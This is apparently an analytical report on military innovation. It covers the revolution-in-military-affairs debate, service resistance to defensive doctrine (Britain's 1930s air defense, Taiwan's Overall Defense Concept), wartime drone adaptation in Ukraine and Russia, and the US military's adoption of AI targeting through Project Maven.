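In 1991 Marshall asked Krepinevich to study whether the Soviet theorists had been right. His assessment, which began circulating in 1992, started a decade of argument in Washington over what became known as a "revolution in military affairs". Krepinevich defined such a revolution as a combination of new technology, operational concepts and organization that greatly increases what armed forces can do, often tenfold or more. Marshall preferred that phrase to the Soviet-style "military-technical revolution" because he thought technology would be the least important part.

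The believers have good evidence that the change was large. A Pentagon advisory panel estimated after the Gulf War that guided munitions were 12 to 20 times as effective as unguided ones per target destroyed. Planners began asking how many targets one aircraft could hit, rather than how many aircraft a target needed. In a September 2003 test, one B-2 released 80 guided bombs at 80 separate points in less than 30 seconds.

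*The Long Search for a Surgical Strike* (Mets 2001) concludes that air power was transformed rather than revolutionized, because the change took so long and depended on several technologies maturing together. *Military Innovation and the American Revolution in Military Affairs* (Tomes 2004) dates the main innovations to 1973–1986 and argues that the weapons of 1991 only seemed to appear suddenly. The political scientist Stephen Biddle goes further and denies that conventional war has had any revolutionary period since 1918. He accepts that precision air power was necessary to the quick defeat of the Taliban in 2001, but thinks it was far from sufficient.

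Marshall thought the revolution had barely begun. He compared the Gulf War to Cambrai in 1917, where the British first massed tanks but could not exploit the breakthrough. In 1993 he placed the American military "perhaps in 1922" on the way to the armored and carrier warfare of the Second World War, and in 2008 he said it was still "not at 1930." Others at a 2009 workshop thought this absurd, given how many guided weapons the United States was using. Marshall replied that it had used them mostly to do familiar jobs more efficiently, against enemies who had nothing similar. He thought progress should be judged by how far American forces had changed to cope with a capable opponent that had its own guided weapons and targeting networks.

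"Revolution" is a fair word for the change in air attacks on fixed targets, since the definition depends on the size of the change and not its speed, but it is too strong for armed forces as a whole. American tank crews still relied on guns in 2007, sensibly, because a fast shell reaches its target before the target can move. Marshall's test is also harder to pass, and it fits this report's definition of reorientation better than a count of bombs does.

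The part of precision strike closest to AI had made the least progress. In 1998 the Pentagon's research agency and the Air Force began developing LOCAAS, a small powered weapon that would search an area and recognize targets by itself. Watts judged the recognition software fairly mature, but Air Force leaders insisted on adding a data link so that a person could watch the weapon and intervene. He saw this as cultural resistance, but it was also a sensible precaution, since the weapon might mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy missile launcher. The Air Force never fielded LOCAAS.

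## Do armed services resist a defensive doctrine more than an offensive one?

Carriers, atomic bombers and precision strike all gave armed services better ways to attack. AI could also help a country stop attacks, by tracking incoming missiles and drones and assigning an interceptor to each. The historical record only partly supports the view of some political scientists that services prefer the offensive, which would make officers slow to build a doctrine around that job. Services do resist changes that take money and careers away from their existing forces, and a shift to defense often does this. But Britain built a new air defense system in little more than five years, under an air force that believed in bombers.

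### Why officers might prefer to attack

The argument grew out of attempts to explain why Europeans favored the offensive before the war in 1914. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes how they came to believe that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short, a "brief storm" in the German chancellor's words. They largely overlooked the American Civil War, in which entrenched defenders had slaughtered attackers.

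Snyder, in *Ideology of the Offensive*, attributes offensive doctrine to the biases and interests of military planners. French officers, for example, wanted an army of long-serving regulars, while many politicians preferred to rely on reservists. The officers thought reservists were fit mainly for defense, so a doctrine of immediate attack gave them an argument for keeping the regulars and letting officers run them.

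Posen and Van Evera extend the argument to armed services in general. Attacking usually takes more forces than holding ground, so an offensive doctrine justifies a larger budget. It also protects a service's autonomy, since civilians find it harder to interfere in a complicated campaign abroad. Finally, the attacker chooses the time and place, so its units can follow a rehearsed plan instead of reacting to the enemy's.

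In a later work, *Militarism* (2001), Van Evera adds that services exaggerate threats that justify more of their existing forces and play down threats that would require different ones. For example, British admirals in the 1930s paid little attention to German submarines, a threat that would have been a reason to spend less on battleships. Van Evera also quotes many officers praising attack, including General Henry Arnold, the American air commander, who said in 1946, "I don't like the word 'defense.'"

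Quotations like Arnold's are easy to collect and prove little about officers as a group. *Civil-Military Relations and Strategy* (Kimminau, 2001) tested more systematically whether officers favor offense, by comparing what American officers and civilians wrote about strategy between 1995 and 2000. The officers were more offense-minded overall, but the gap was large only in texts on doctrine. On national missile defense, the civilians were more offense-minded. The study covers one country over a few years and measures words rather than budgets. Still, the missile defense result is relevant here because missile defense is close to what AI would be used for.

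Airmen may also have a sound reason to favor attack. Defending soldiers can dig in and wait, but a fighter plane can't take cover in the air and soon runs out of fuel. In a study for the US Air Force's Air University, Major Carter concludes that air defense has no advantage of position or time. If so, some of the apparent bias toward attack before the Second World War was a reasonable judgment, because nobody could detect aircraft until they were close.

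### Kier's reply

Kier denies that armed services inherently prefer offense. The French army's history is hard to reconcile with the theory that services favor offense because it brings them money and autonomy. The army attacked recklessly in 1914 and planned for tightly controlled defense in the 1920s, yet it presumably wanted both in each period. Kier attributes the later doctrine to the officers' low opinion of one-year conscripts.

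Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, objects that France and Britain lost because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because the doctrines were flawed. This objection concerns why France fell, so it leaves Kier's explanation of where the doctrine came from largely intact. A simpler rival explanation for the doctrine is that France had lost more than 1.3 million soldiers in the First World War, which would make most armies cautious about attacking.

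Posen, too, allows for exceptions when a frightened government overrules its officers, as in British air defense.

### From a radio trial to the Battle of Britain

On February 26, 1935, the physicist Robert Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins watched a small screen near Daventry, in central England, while a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam of a BBC transmitter. When the bomber came closer, the signal on the screen began to pulse. They estimated that they could observe the plane from about eight miles away, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015).

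| Step | Date | Months after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trial near Daventry | February 1935 | 0 |
| RAF creates Fighter Command | July 1936 | 17 |
| Three radar stations and a "filter room" take part in an exercise | August 1937 | About 30 |
| Cabinet decides to favor fighters over bombers | December 1937 | 34 |
| Radar chain begins a constant watch | April 1939 | 49 |
| Battle of Britain begins | July 1940 | 64 |

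Radar was only the first part of the system. DeGering's *Radar Contact* describes coastal stations with 350-foot steel towers that sent out radio pulses and 240-foot wooden towers that received the echoes, eventually from as far as 120 miles away. Operators reported each echo to the filter room, which later moved to Fighter Command's headquarters outside London. Several stations often detected the same aircraft but disagreed about its position, so the filter room staff compared the reports and settled on a single track.

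They passed the track to plotting rooms, where women and men with headsets pushed markers across a large map. A group headquarters, responsible for one region of the country, chose which squadrons to send up. A controller in one of the group's sectors then guided the pilots toward the raid by radio, giving them a course and height until they could see the enemy. The radar faced out to sea, so once the bombers crossed the coast, volunteers on the ground followed them by eye and ear.

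Radar could warn commanders of a raid, but they needed radio control to steer fighters into it. They also needed the filter room to keep pilots from chasing the same bombers under three different labels. The information had to move fast. According to calculations in a report on the 1937 exercise, each sector needed one position a minute for every raid, so a sector handling four raids needed four a minute, and there were 27 sectors. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describes an early device so unreliable that the staff soon discarded it and telephoned the results instead.

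The RAF began practicing how to intercept bombers before it had a radar chain, much as officers at the American Naval War College worked out how to fight with equipment they did not yet have. In 1936, at the urging of the scientist Henry Tizard, pilots at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, began experimenting with steering fighters onto bombers by radio.

Britain's air defense system was barely ready in time for the war. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, 43 months after the trial, radar gave only partial cover along the coast from the Wash to Dungeness, and many fighter squadrons flew obsolete aircraft. The air defenses had about a third of the antiaircraft guns and searchlights that planners wanted. If war had come then, historians might now cite British air defense as a failed reform.

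By the summer of 1940 the RAF had about 600 Hurricanes and Spitfires to face nearly 1,000 German fighters and more than 1,400 bombers. Because radar gave warning, the fighters could wait on the ground instead of burning fuel on patrol, which restored some of the time that Carter says air defenders lack. The information was often wrong. On August 15 inexperienced operators in the north estimated a raid at about 30 aircraft when it had well over 100, but the controller still got his squadrons to the right place. Fighter Command's chief, Hugh Dowding, wrote in his official dispatch, published in The Gazette, that the Germans had to destroy or paralyze his command before they could invade, but they failed to do either.

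### Who deserves the credit?

The RAF's leaders expected bombers to decide the next war. Their 1923 plan for the home air force had 35 bomber squadrons and 17 fighter squadrons, and in late 1937 they asked for another large bomber program. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense, rejected it. He argued that Germany needed a quick victory, while Britain needed only to survive the first blow and outlast its enemy. Fighters were also cheaper. The Cabinet agreed that December. Posen treats the decision as a clear case of civilians imposing a defensive doctrine on a reluctant service.

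Rosen responds that the RAF had been building the defenses for years. By the end of the First World War, Britain already had 16 squadrons of home-defense fighters, 480 antiaircraft guns and 706 searchlights under centralized control. The RAF kept plotting rooms and a warning organization through the 1920s. Dowding, who then ran RAF research, granted the money for the first radar station in 1935. The Air Ministry ordered 600 Hurricanes and 310 Spitfires in June 1936, eighteen months before Inskip's decision. The classified history by the RAF's Air Historical Branch likewise begins with the growth of the air defense system before 1935, though a service's historians have some reason to credit their own service.

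The dates support Rosen's account of the air defense system and Posen's account of spending. The RAF had tested radar and a filter room together four months before the Cabinet made its decision, but its leaders, left to themselves, would have kept putting bombers first. Van Evera reports that the Air Staff tried to shut down the Spitfire and Hurricane production lines as late as May 1940. He relies on a single article for this, but if it is correct, the resistance continued for more than two years after the Cabinet's decision.

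The RAF also had to give up less for Fighter Command than it might seem. Some bomber squadrons lost money, but the defenders were still pilots, in their own command, under one of the service's most senior officers. The change does not appear unusually slow, whether it is counted from the radar trial or from the German raids of 1917. From the radar trial, it took about as long as Polaris and less time than Strategic Air Command's. From the 1917 raids, it took 23 years, about as long as the US Navy needed to write its carrier doctrine after creating the Bureau of Aeronautics.

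### Taiwan's argument over small weapons

Taiwan offers a recent peacetime test. In 2018 War on the Rocks put Taiwan's defense budget at $10 billion against China's $154 billion, and its fighter force at 420 against 1,490. In 2017 Admiral Lee Hsi-min, chief of the general staff, had proposed the Overall Defense Concept as an alternative to Taiwan's older strategy of fighting across the whole Taiwan Strait and wearing the enemy down. Sen's *Eye on Disruption* divides Lee's concept into three phases: keep the force alive, fight the decisive battle near the coast, and destroy the invaders at the landing beach.

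The plan depends on many small, mobile weapons. These include truck-mounted antiship missiles, short-range air defenses, naval mines, mobile artillery and drones (Taipei Times, 2021). A missile truck can hide under a bridge, whereas China knows where every runway and naval pier is. The small weapons are also much cheaper to run than fighters or large warships. In the speech *Taiwan's Overall Defense Concept*, Lee (2021) warned that Taiwan would fail if it kept using traditional methods.

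Supporters were not always so blunt. A 2020 article in The Diplomat explaining the concept said the small weapons would complement traditional platforms. By 2022, Lee was calling for a "paradigm shift" away from expensive platforms, according to a War on the Rocks review of his book.

The services kept buying large platforms. In 2019, the year Lee retired, Washington approved the sale of 108 Abrams tanks and 66 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Ryan's *The Overall Defence Concept* describes purchases that went against Lee's proposal and quotes the analyst Ryan Hass, who in 2021 noted the defense ministry's "seemingly uneven follow-through." President Tsai Ing-wen endorsed asymmetric weapons in her 2020 inaugural address, but her government also bought the tanks and fighters. Unlike Inskip, she did not refuse to fund what the services wanted most.

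Pilots and ship captains had careers at stake, but they also had a serious argument. *Taiwan's Evolving Defense Strategy* (2025), a paper from Taiwan's defense research institute, cites Chinese flights into the island's air defense zone as one of the pressures Taiwan faces. An F-16 can meet those aircraft and escort them away, but a hidden missile truck can't. Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from Lee and people who agree with him, so the officers' objections may have been stronger than they sound.

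Taiwan is therefore weak evidence that armed services dislike defense in general, because the tanks and fighters were also meant to defend the island. The services resisted giving up the large platforms around which they had organized their careers and training.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived interest in Lee's ideas. ASPI's *A complicated history of preparing for war* records that Taiwan lengthened conscription from four months to a year in 2024. The Ministry of National Defense's official strategy is now "resolute defense and multi-domain deterrence," and asymmetric warfare is one part of it.

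In 2026 Taiwan's legislature was the most visible obstacle. The Cabinet wanted a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $39 billion) over eight years, but opposition parties capped it at NT$780 billion (Chuang, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*, 2026). The cuts removed money for drones made in Taiwan. In June the Cabinet asked for NT$210 billion over six years to replace it (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones*, 2026).

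Lawmakers then changed their position and passed a drone procurement bill on August 27 (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026). The bill gives priority to uncrewed vehicles made in Taiwan and caps spending at NT$240 billion, though the legislature can raise the cap. A week later, the Cabinet requested another NT$607.6 billion, partly for drones and new surface-to-air defenses (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget*, 2026).

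Puel (2026), in *De l'Ukraine au détroit de Taïwan*, even says that Taipei has transformed its military doctrine by looking to Ukraine. That may be true of the written doctrine and exercises, but money approved in August cannot have equipped most of the force by November, nine years after Lee's proposal.

How well the new doctrine would work is also uncertain. Roy (2026), in *How useful are the Ukraine and Iran wars to Taiwan's defence strategy?*, notes that drones featured heavily in the 2026 Han Kuang exercises but warns that they may be hard to adapt to local conditions. An Australian expert quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China* (2026) doubts that drones will fundamentally change the military balance. The strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, too wide for most of the small drones used in Ukraine to cross, although Lee's plan would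 need them mainly near the coast.

### Would AI-guided defenses meet the same resistance?

Resistance to AI-guided defenses would probably depend on who owned them and what they replaced. During the Cold War, Van Evera notes, the US Army was less willing than the other services to limit missile defenses, which it operated, and more willing to limit the long-range nuclear weapons of the Air Force and Navy. An army that already has missile batteries would likely welcome software that tracks more targets and wastes fewer interceptors, because the crews would keep their jobs and their branch would have a stronger claim on the budget.

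Resistance to defense against cheap drones is harder to predict because every unit needs that defense. A tank battalion would have to give up soldiers and training time for a task that brings its officers little credit. But those soldiers would be protecting themselves, so they would have more reason to cooperate than they do with most reforms. The strongest resistance might come from air forces if AI-guided interceptors on the ground began taking over work that fighter pilots now do. That would resemble Taiwan's dispute more than Britain's, since Fighter Command kept its pilots.

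Armed services may be more willing to let a machine decide to fire in defense than in attack. By the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries could fire automatically, while the Air Force insisted that a person be able to stop LOCAAS, its experimental weapon that searched for ground targets. A crew under missile attack has only seconds to act, and an incoming missile usually has nobody aboard. Crewed aircraft flying nearby make the decision harder.

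Officers will also say that destroying drones at the factory or launch site is cheaper than shooting them down one by one. They may be right, especially if an interceptor costs more than the drone it destroys, so a preference for attack would not by itself show bias. The research is little help in telling bias from sound judgment, because much of it concerns European armies before 1914 and between the world wars, when defense meant trenches, forts and crewed fighters.

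The highest rank that drone-defense officers can reach would be a more practical sign of resistance. Dowding was an air chief marshal, one step below the RAF's highest rank. A drone-defense branch with no posts above colonel would fail Rosen's test, which requires a path to high rank, however much the government spends on interceptors.

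## How much faster do militaries change in war?

War can speed up military reform by years, but it doesn't always. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within 31 months Ukraine had a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, and by 2026 drones were carrying out most strikes at the front. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 but took almost four years to publish a new manual for fighting the insurgents there. War alone explains Ukraine's speed less well than the fact that Ukraine was fighting for its survival, close to its own workshops, with weapons cheap enough to throw away.

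### From volunteer units to a separate branch

Ukraine had fought a limited war in the eastern region of Donbas for eight years before the invasion, but that war changed little. Private companies began to make drones, but *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes their output as tiny. In 2021 the defense minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, said the acquisition system had met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment between 2014 and 2020.

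After the invasion, volunteers and individual units acquired large numbers of drones. The office of the President of Ukraine later described the drones' role in 2022 as large-scale but still supporting. In February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in the address *I signed a decree initiating the establishment of a separate branch*. The branch had a commander by June, and in September Zelensky signed the law that made it permanent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law establishing Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces*.

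Ukraine ordered its first service-wide drone organization two years after the 2022 invasion, or ten years if we count from 2014. The US Navy took eleven years to get from Ely's flight to the Bureau of Aeronautics. But Britain created Fighter Command in peacetime, only 17 months after its radar trial.

At first, the new branch mostly supplied, trained and supported existing drone units rather than reorganizing the army, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*. Some of those units then grew because of their performance. In February 2025, the commanders of five of them launched a joint effort called the Drone Line, and one of the units, Rarog, expanded from a battalion to a regiment, according to the Ukrainian Ground Forces.

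By late 2026 the change had spread well beyond the new branch. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 302,000 Russian casualties from drones by late October, or about 30,000 a month. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces counted just over 50,000 Russian soldiers hit in the three autumn months, or about 17,000 a month. Drone crews in ordinary brigades and other forces probably accounted for much of the difference, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ and all the counts are Ukrainian.

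Estimates of drones' share of the fighting also vary. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, put it at 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from the summer of 2026, puts it at roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. By either estimate, most of the relevant force was fighting with drones about four years after the invasion.

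Ukraine's written guidance came after the practice. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agreed on replacing soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems, but had not yet made this a formal strategy.

### How a complaint becomes a new drone

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Colonel Rachael Hoagland, a US Army acquisition officer who spent seven months in Ukraine, describes how crews and manufacturers there adapt their drones. Manufacturers print a QR code on each drone. If Russian jamming starts to defeat a drone's radio, the crew can scan the code and reach the company's engineers at any hour, without going through a program office. Brigades also have workshops that try their own fixes and pass on the ones that work. The manufacturer can put a change into its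 next production run within days or weeks.

The state mainly certifies products and pays for them. Brigades get their own monthly budgets. They can also order through a government marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, and leave reviews that other units and the procurement agency can read. Under a third scheme, e-Points, units earn points for verified kills and exchange them for equipment from an online market linked to more than three thousand companies. Units can therefore quickly stop ordering drones that perform badly. The points probably also draw crews toward targets that a camera can confirm and away from useful work that earns no points.

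Software changes even faster. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that Delta, the program that shows Ukrainian commanders where drones, troops and targets are, gets updates in days rather than months. Kreps describes Delta as a top-down program with NATO sponsorship, while CSIS traces it to a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas in 2016. Both say it took its present form through constant changes during the fighting.

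The government also cut the time a new weapon spends in the approval system.

| Stage | Before 2022 | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | As little as two weeks for unmanned systems |

The two-week figure comes from Steckler and the other figures come from CSIS. The second row overstates the gain, because the older projects included missiles and other complex systems, while many of the newer ones were small drones or software. A fairer example is the Palyanitsa cruise missile, which went from concept to prototype in a year and a half. Ukraine also postponed some of the approval work instead of speeding it up. New weapons need only a temporary wartime permit, and officials expect all of them to go through the full approval procedure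 once the fighting ends.

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and planned to make more than 7 million in 2026. In October 2025 a senior Ukrainian officer said the armed forces were using about 9,000 a day, which comes to about 3.3 million a year.

### What the pilots still do

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone typically steers it into the target by watching video from its camera. Jamming or a hill can cut the radio link in the last seconds. AI-assisted terminal guidance then takes over by following the image of the chosen target. One Ukrainian company sells a module that does this for about $300.

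CSIS reported that AI-assisted navigation, including this last stretch, raised the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A unit could then expect to use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. The study relied on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, rather than a controlled trial. It also counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so a drone that reaches a tank may still miss the weak spot that would destroy it. CSIS's later study of Ukrainian procurement gives a slightly smaller rise, from about 20 percent to as much as 70 percent.

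Even so, AI guidance has spread more slowly than drones. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's output. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher behind these studies, that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. The military probably fell short of that, because in August 2026 Steckler still said that purely pilot-operated FPVs vastly outnumbered semi-autonomous ones.

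People remain essential to almost every mission. According to CSIS, a typical FPV strike involves three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that a new FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPVs and no infantry, but operators controlled the machines remotely. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

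Fiber-optic drones, one of the most successful recent answers to jamming, keep the pilot in control. Each drone unspools a thin cable behind it, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. This solution was simpler than autonomy and was ready sooner. In April 2026, fiber-optic drones made up 32 percent of the strike drones Ukrainian forces used. In the National Guard, their share rose from about a fifth to 70 percent (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

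Ukraine has rebuilt its way of fighting around drones, but not yet around autonomous drones. It has gone further with AI in intelligence work. CSIS reported that software had replaced 99 percent of the human labor in some analysis of audio and text, such as intercepted Russian communications.

Drones have limits that better software may not remove. When Russian troops attacked under fog toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on November 13, 2026, the daily count of Russian soldiers hit by Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces fell from 688 to 437 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

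### The generals who thought FPVs were too crude

The defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that some top Ukrainian commanders at first resisted first-person-view (FPV) drones, and later fiber-optic drones, because both looked low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage as a result. Front-line units kept demanding the drones, and senior leaders gave way because they would otherwise have lost more ground.

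This account rests on one analyst and seems to conflict with what Ukrainians told Hoagland, that they had fielded fiber-optic drones first and Russia had then outproduced them. Both could be true if Ukrainian units tried the drones early but their superiors were slow to order them in bulk, which is the usual pattern when change comes from below. The generals had been wrong to resist FPVs, yet they also resisted the next cheap device.

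### Russia's adaptation

Russia has learned in much the same way, though it started with a larger industry and a more rigid army. Since at least mid-2023, both countries have been working on drones that recognize targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Russian military writers called Delta a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia began building an equivalent called Svod. Russian drone units also adopted Glaz/Groza, software that civilians developed to meet front-line needs. CSIS adds that Russia effectively shelved a twenty-year-old plan for a single top-down command network in favor of these simpler tools.

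Russia's strength is mass production. In October 2025 it sent roughly 5,300 Shahed-type long-range drones against Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. It then added faster, jet-powered drones. In December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were shooting down 80 percent of the jet-powered drones but called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

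Russia may also be ahead in autonomy. CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous, but says in the same paper that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy. The safest reading is that the V2U can do more of a mission alone than other drones at the front, and that Russia is still working on the rest.

Russian commanders have also tried to bring scattered drone units under central control. The Institute for the Study of War warned that this could make the units less effective. Central control makes it easier to supply and train thousands of crews, but it can also keep the best ones from improvising. Ukraine faced the same choice and, at least at first, left its existing units mostly as they were.

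### Iraq, where war was not enough

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and was soon fighting an insurgency. Steckler points out that the Army and Marine Corps did not start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine for several years. They published the manual in December 2006, 45 months after the invasion. That was only about two years faster than in peacetime, when the Army took six years, from 1976 to 1982, to replace its main field manual.

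Better-protected vehicles were also slow to arrive. Roadside bombs were killing troops in Humvees, whose flat undersides took the full force of a blast. Mine-resistant vehicles, whose raised, V-shaped hulls deflect blasts, already existed. Marines in western Iraq urgently requested more than a thousand in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007, under Defense Secretary Robert Gates. Manufacturers then delivered thousands within about a year. Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delays.

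Some American units did adapt quickly. In 2006 an Army task force called ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters in Iraq, and its commander said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. But Steckler argues that the Army treated drones as aids for helicopter pilots and never built on the experiment.

### Danger, distance and price

Defeat in Iraq would have harmed the United States but not ended it, so the Pentagon could keep funding its other plans, and officers could reasonably treat counterinsurgency as temporary. Ukrainian leaders had no such option. Ukrainian soldiers who might lose their own towns also had a strong reason to report equipment problems.

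Distance slowed American learning in Iraq. A Ukrainian engineer can visit the front and bring a broken drone back to the workshop, whereas a vehicle designer in the United States was about 6,000 miles from Baghdad. The Pentagon also had to send each vehicle, its spare parts and often its mechanics there.

A weapon's price may affect how fast a military adapts as much as danger does. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a drone fails, "we simply stop using it." Fighter jets are too expensive to treat that way. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16s, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months, with some crashes, before they could fly them consistently. Foreign governments caused part of the delay, but even in a war for survival, Ukraine could not learn to use F-16s as quickly as it learned to use FPV drones.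 Defense One (2026) similarly limits the lesson of fast wartime design to modular products that engineers can revise in weeks, such as drones and software.

Russia fits poorly with the argument that danger makes militaries change faster. The war never threatened its survival as it did Ukraine's, yet Russia adapted almost as fast. It had short supply lines, cheap drones and an enemy that punished its mistakes, and those conditions may be enough to speed up change even when a country could choose to stop fighting.

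### What a total war would and would not remove

Steckler argued in August 2026 that a total war with a country such as China would remove most of the barriers to military AI in the United States. Political obstacles would be among the first to disappear, because Congress would stop haggling over budgets and most public opposition would fade. Bureaucratic delays would also shrink. Officers would cling to familiar weapons at first, then relent. Testing would speed up, though commanders would still refuse equipment that endangered their own troops.

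He expects several obstacles to remain: the hardest technical problems, the shortage of factories and parts, and the work of fitting new systems into a large force. He also doubts that leaders would soon give up their authority to approve attacks.

Ukraine's experience supports most of this. Its government cut approval times within a few years, and its generals dropped their objections under pressure. But after more than four years of desperate need, Ukraine still has no drone that can reliably fight without a pilot. It also has trouble making its systems work together. It fields around 400 types of drones, and units still jam each other's frequencies and sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft.

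Industry appears to be less of a barrier in Ukraine, which more than tripled its planned drone output between 2024 and 2026. It relied on cheap labor and Chinese parts, some of which arrived despite Beijing's export restrictions. American manufacturers pay workers roughly ten times as much and would lose all access to those parts in a war with China. Steckler's pessimism about American industry therefore seems justified despite Ukraine's record.

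Iraq is consistent with his argument too, since he limits it to total war. The slow fielding of mine-resistant vehicles is a particularly clear example of a bureaucratic barrier, because industry could build them quickly once a defense secretary insisted. Counterinsurgency doctrine is harder to classify. A new manual required no new technology or industrial capacity, so the delay came mainly from officers' beliefs about their job. A more dangerous war would probably have changed their minds sooner, but Ukraine's generals took time to accept FPV drones even with Russian troops on their soil.

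Steckler warns that wartime change may come too late. Ukraine could give up some territory to gain time, and its allies sent weapons while its own industry grew. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and even then it rushed the B-29 bomber into service and lost more to engine trouble than to enemy fire. In a war over Taiwan, the first weeks could decide whether an invasion force gets ashore. Even a two-week approval process would help little unless the drones, the crews and a plan for using them were already in place.

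## How far has the US military moved since 2017?

Since 2017 the US military has brought AI into most of the headquarters that choose targets, and has fought a war using it. It has moved much more slowly on drones. In December 2026, most of its plans for a large autonomous drone force, including a new command to lead it, were still orders and budget requests.

| Milestone | AI for finding and choosing targets | Autonomous drones |
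|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | Delivered in 2017 | Partial; most drones still need a pilot |
| First dedicated organization | Delivered in 2017 | A small group since 2025; a full command planned for October 2027 |
| First official doctrine | Hegseth ordered work on concepts in January 2026 | No rules of engagement as of August 2026 |
| Most of the relevant force fights the new way | Central Command did in 2026; other headquarters have the software | Not reached |

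### Project Maven goes to war

Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team began with six members. Congress funded it within two months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* places the project's first battlefield deployment in December 2017, eight months after Work set it up.

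Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The early software labeled objects in video. The Maven Smart System, which commanders used in 2026, covers the whole process from finding a target to attacking it.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven's computer vision models search drone and satellite images and put a yellow box around each possible target, and how an analyst then checks the label. An officer then compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that analysts once spent 97 percent of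 their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The September figure is about 3 percent of the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel, but most of the others never choose targets. Someone can also have an account without relying on the software.

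When the Pentagon used Maven in the war with Iran, the project was almost nine years old and the Pentagon had not settled who should run it. An intelligence office had the project first, and two agencies divided the work in 2022. On March 9, 2026, nine days after the first strikes on Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the platform to Stanley's office. He also ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formally approved program in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September.

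### Targets processed and targets struck

| Measure | Targets per day |
|---|---|
| Processed before computer vision | Fewer than 100 |
| Processed with computer vision | About 1,000 |
| Processed with language models added | About 5,000 |
| Struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | More than 1,000 |
| Struck after three weeks | 300–500 |
| Struck on average over the first 38 days | About 340 |

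The processing figures are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests. GZERO Media (2026) takes them from journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven quotes an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Steckler also cites an official of that agency. The figures describe the system's capacity, and staff may never have prepared 5,000 targets in a day.

The strike figures have firmer support. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Al-Monitor's *AI war* (2026) reports the CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day.

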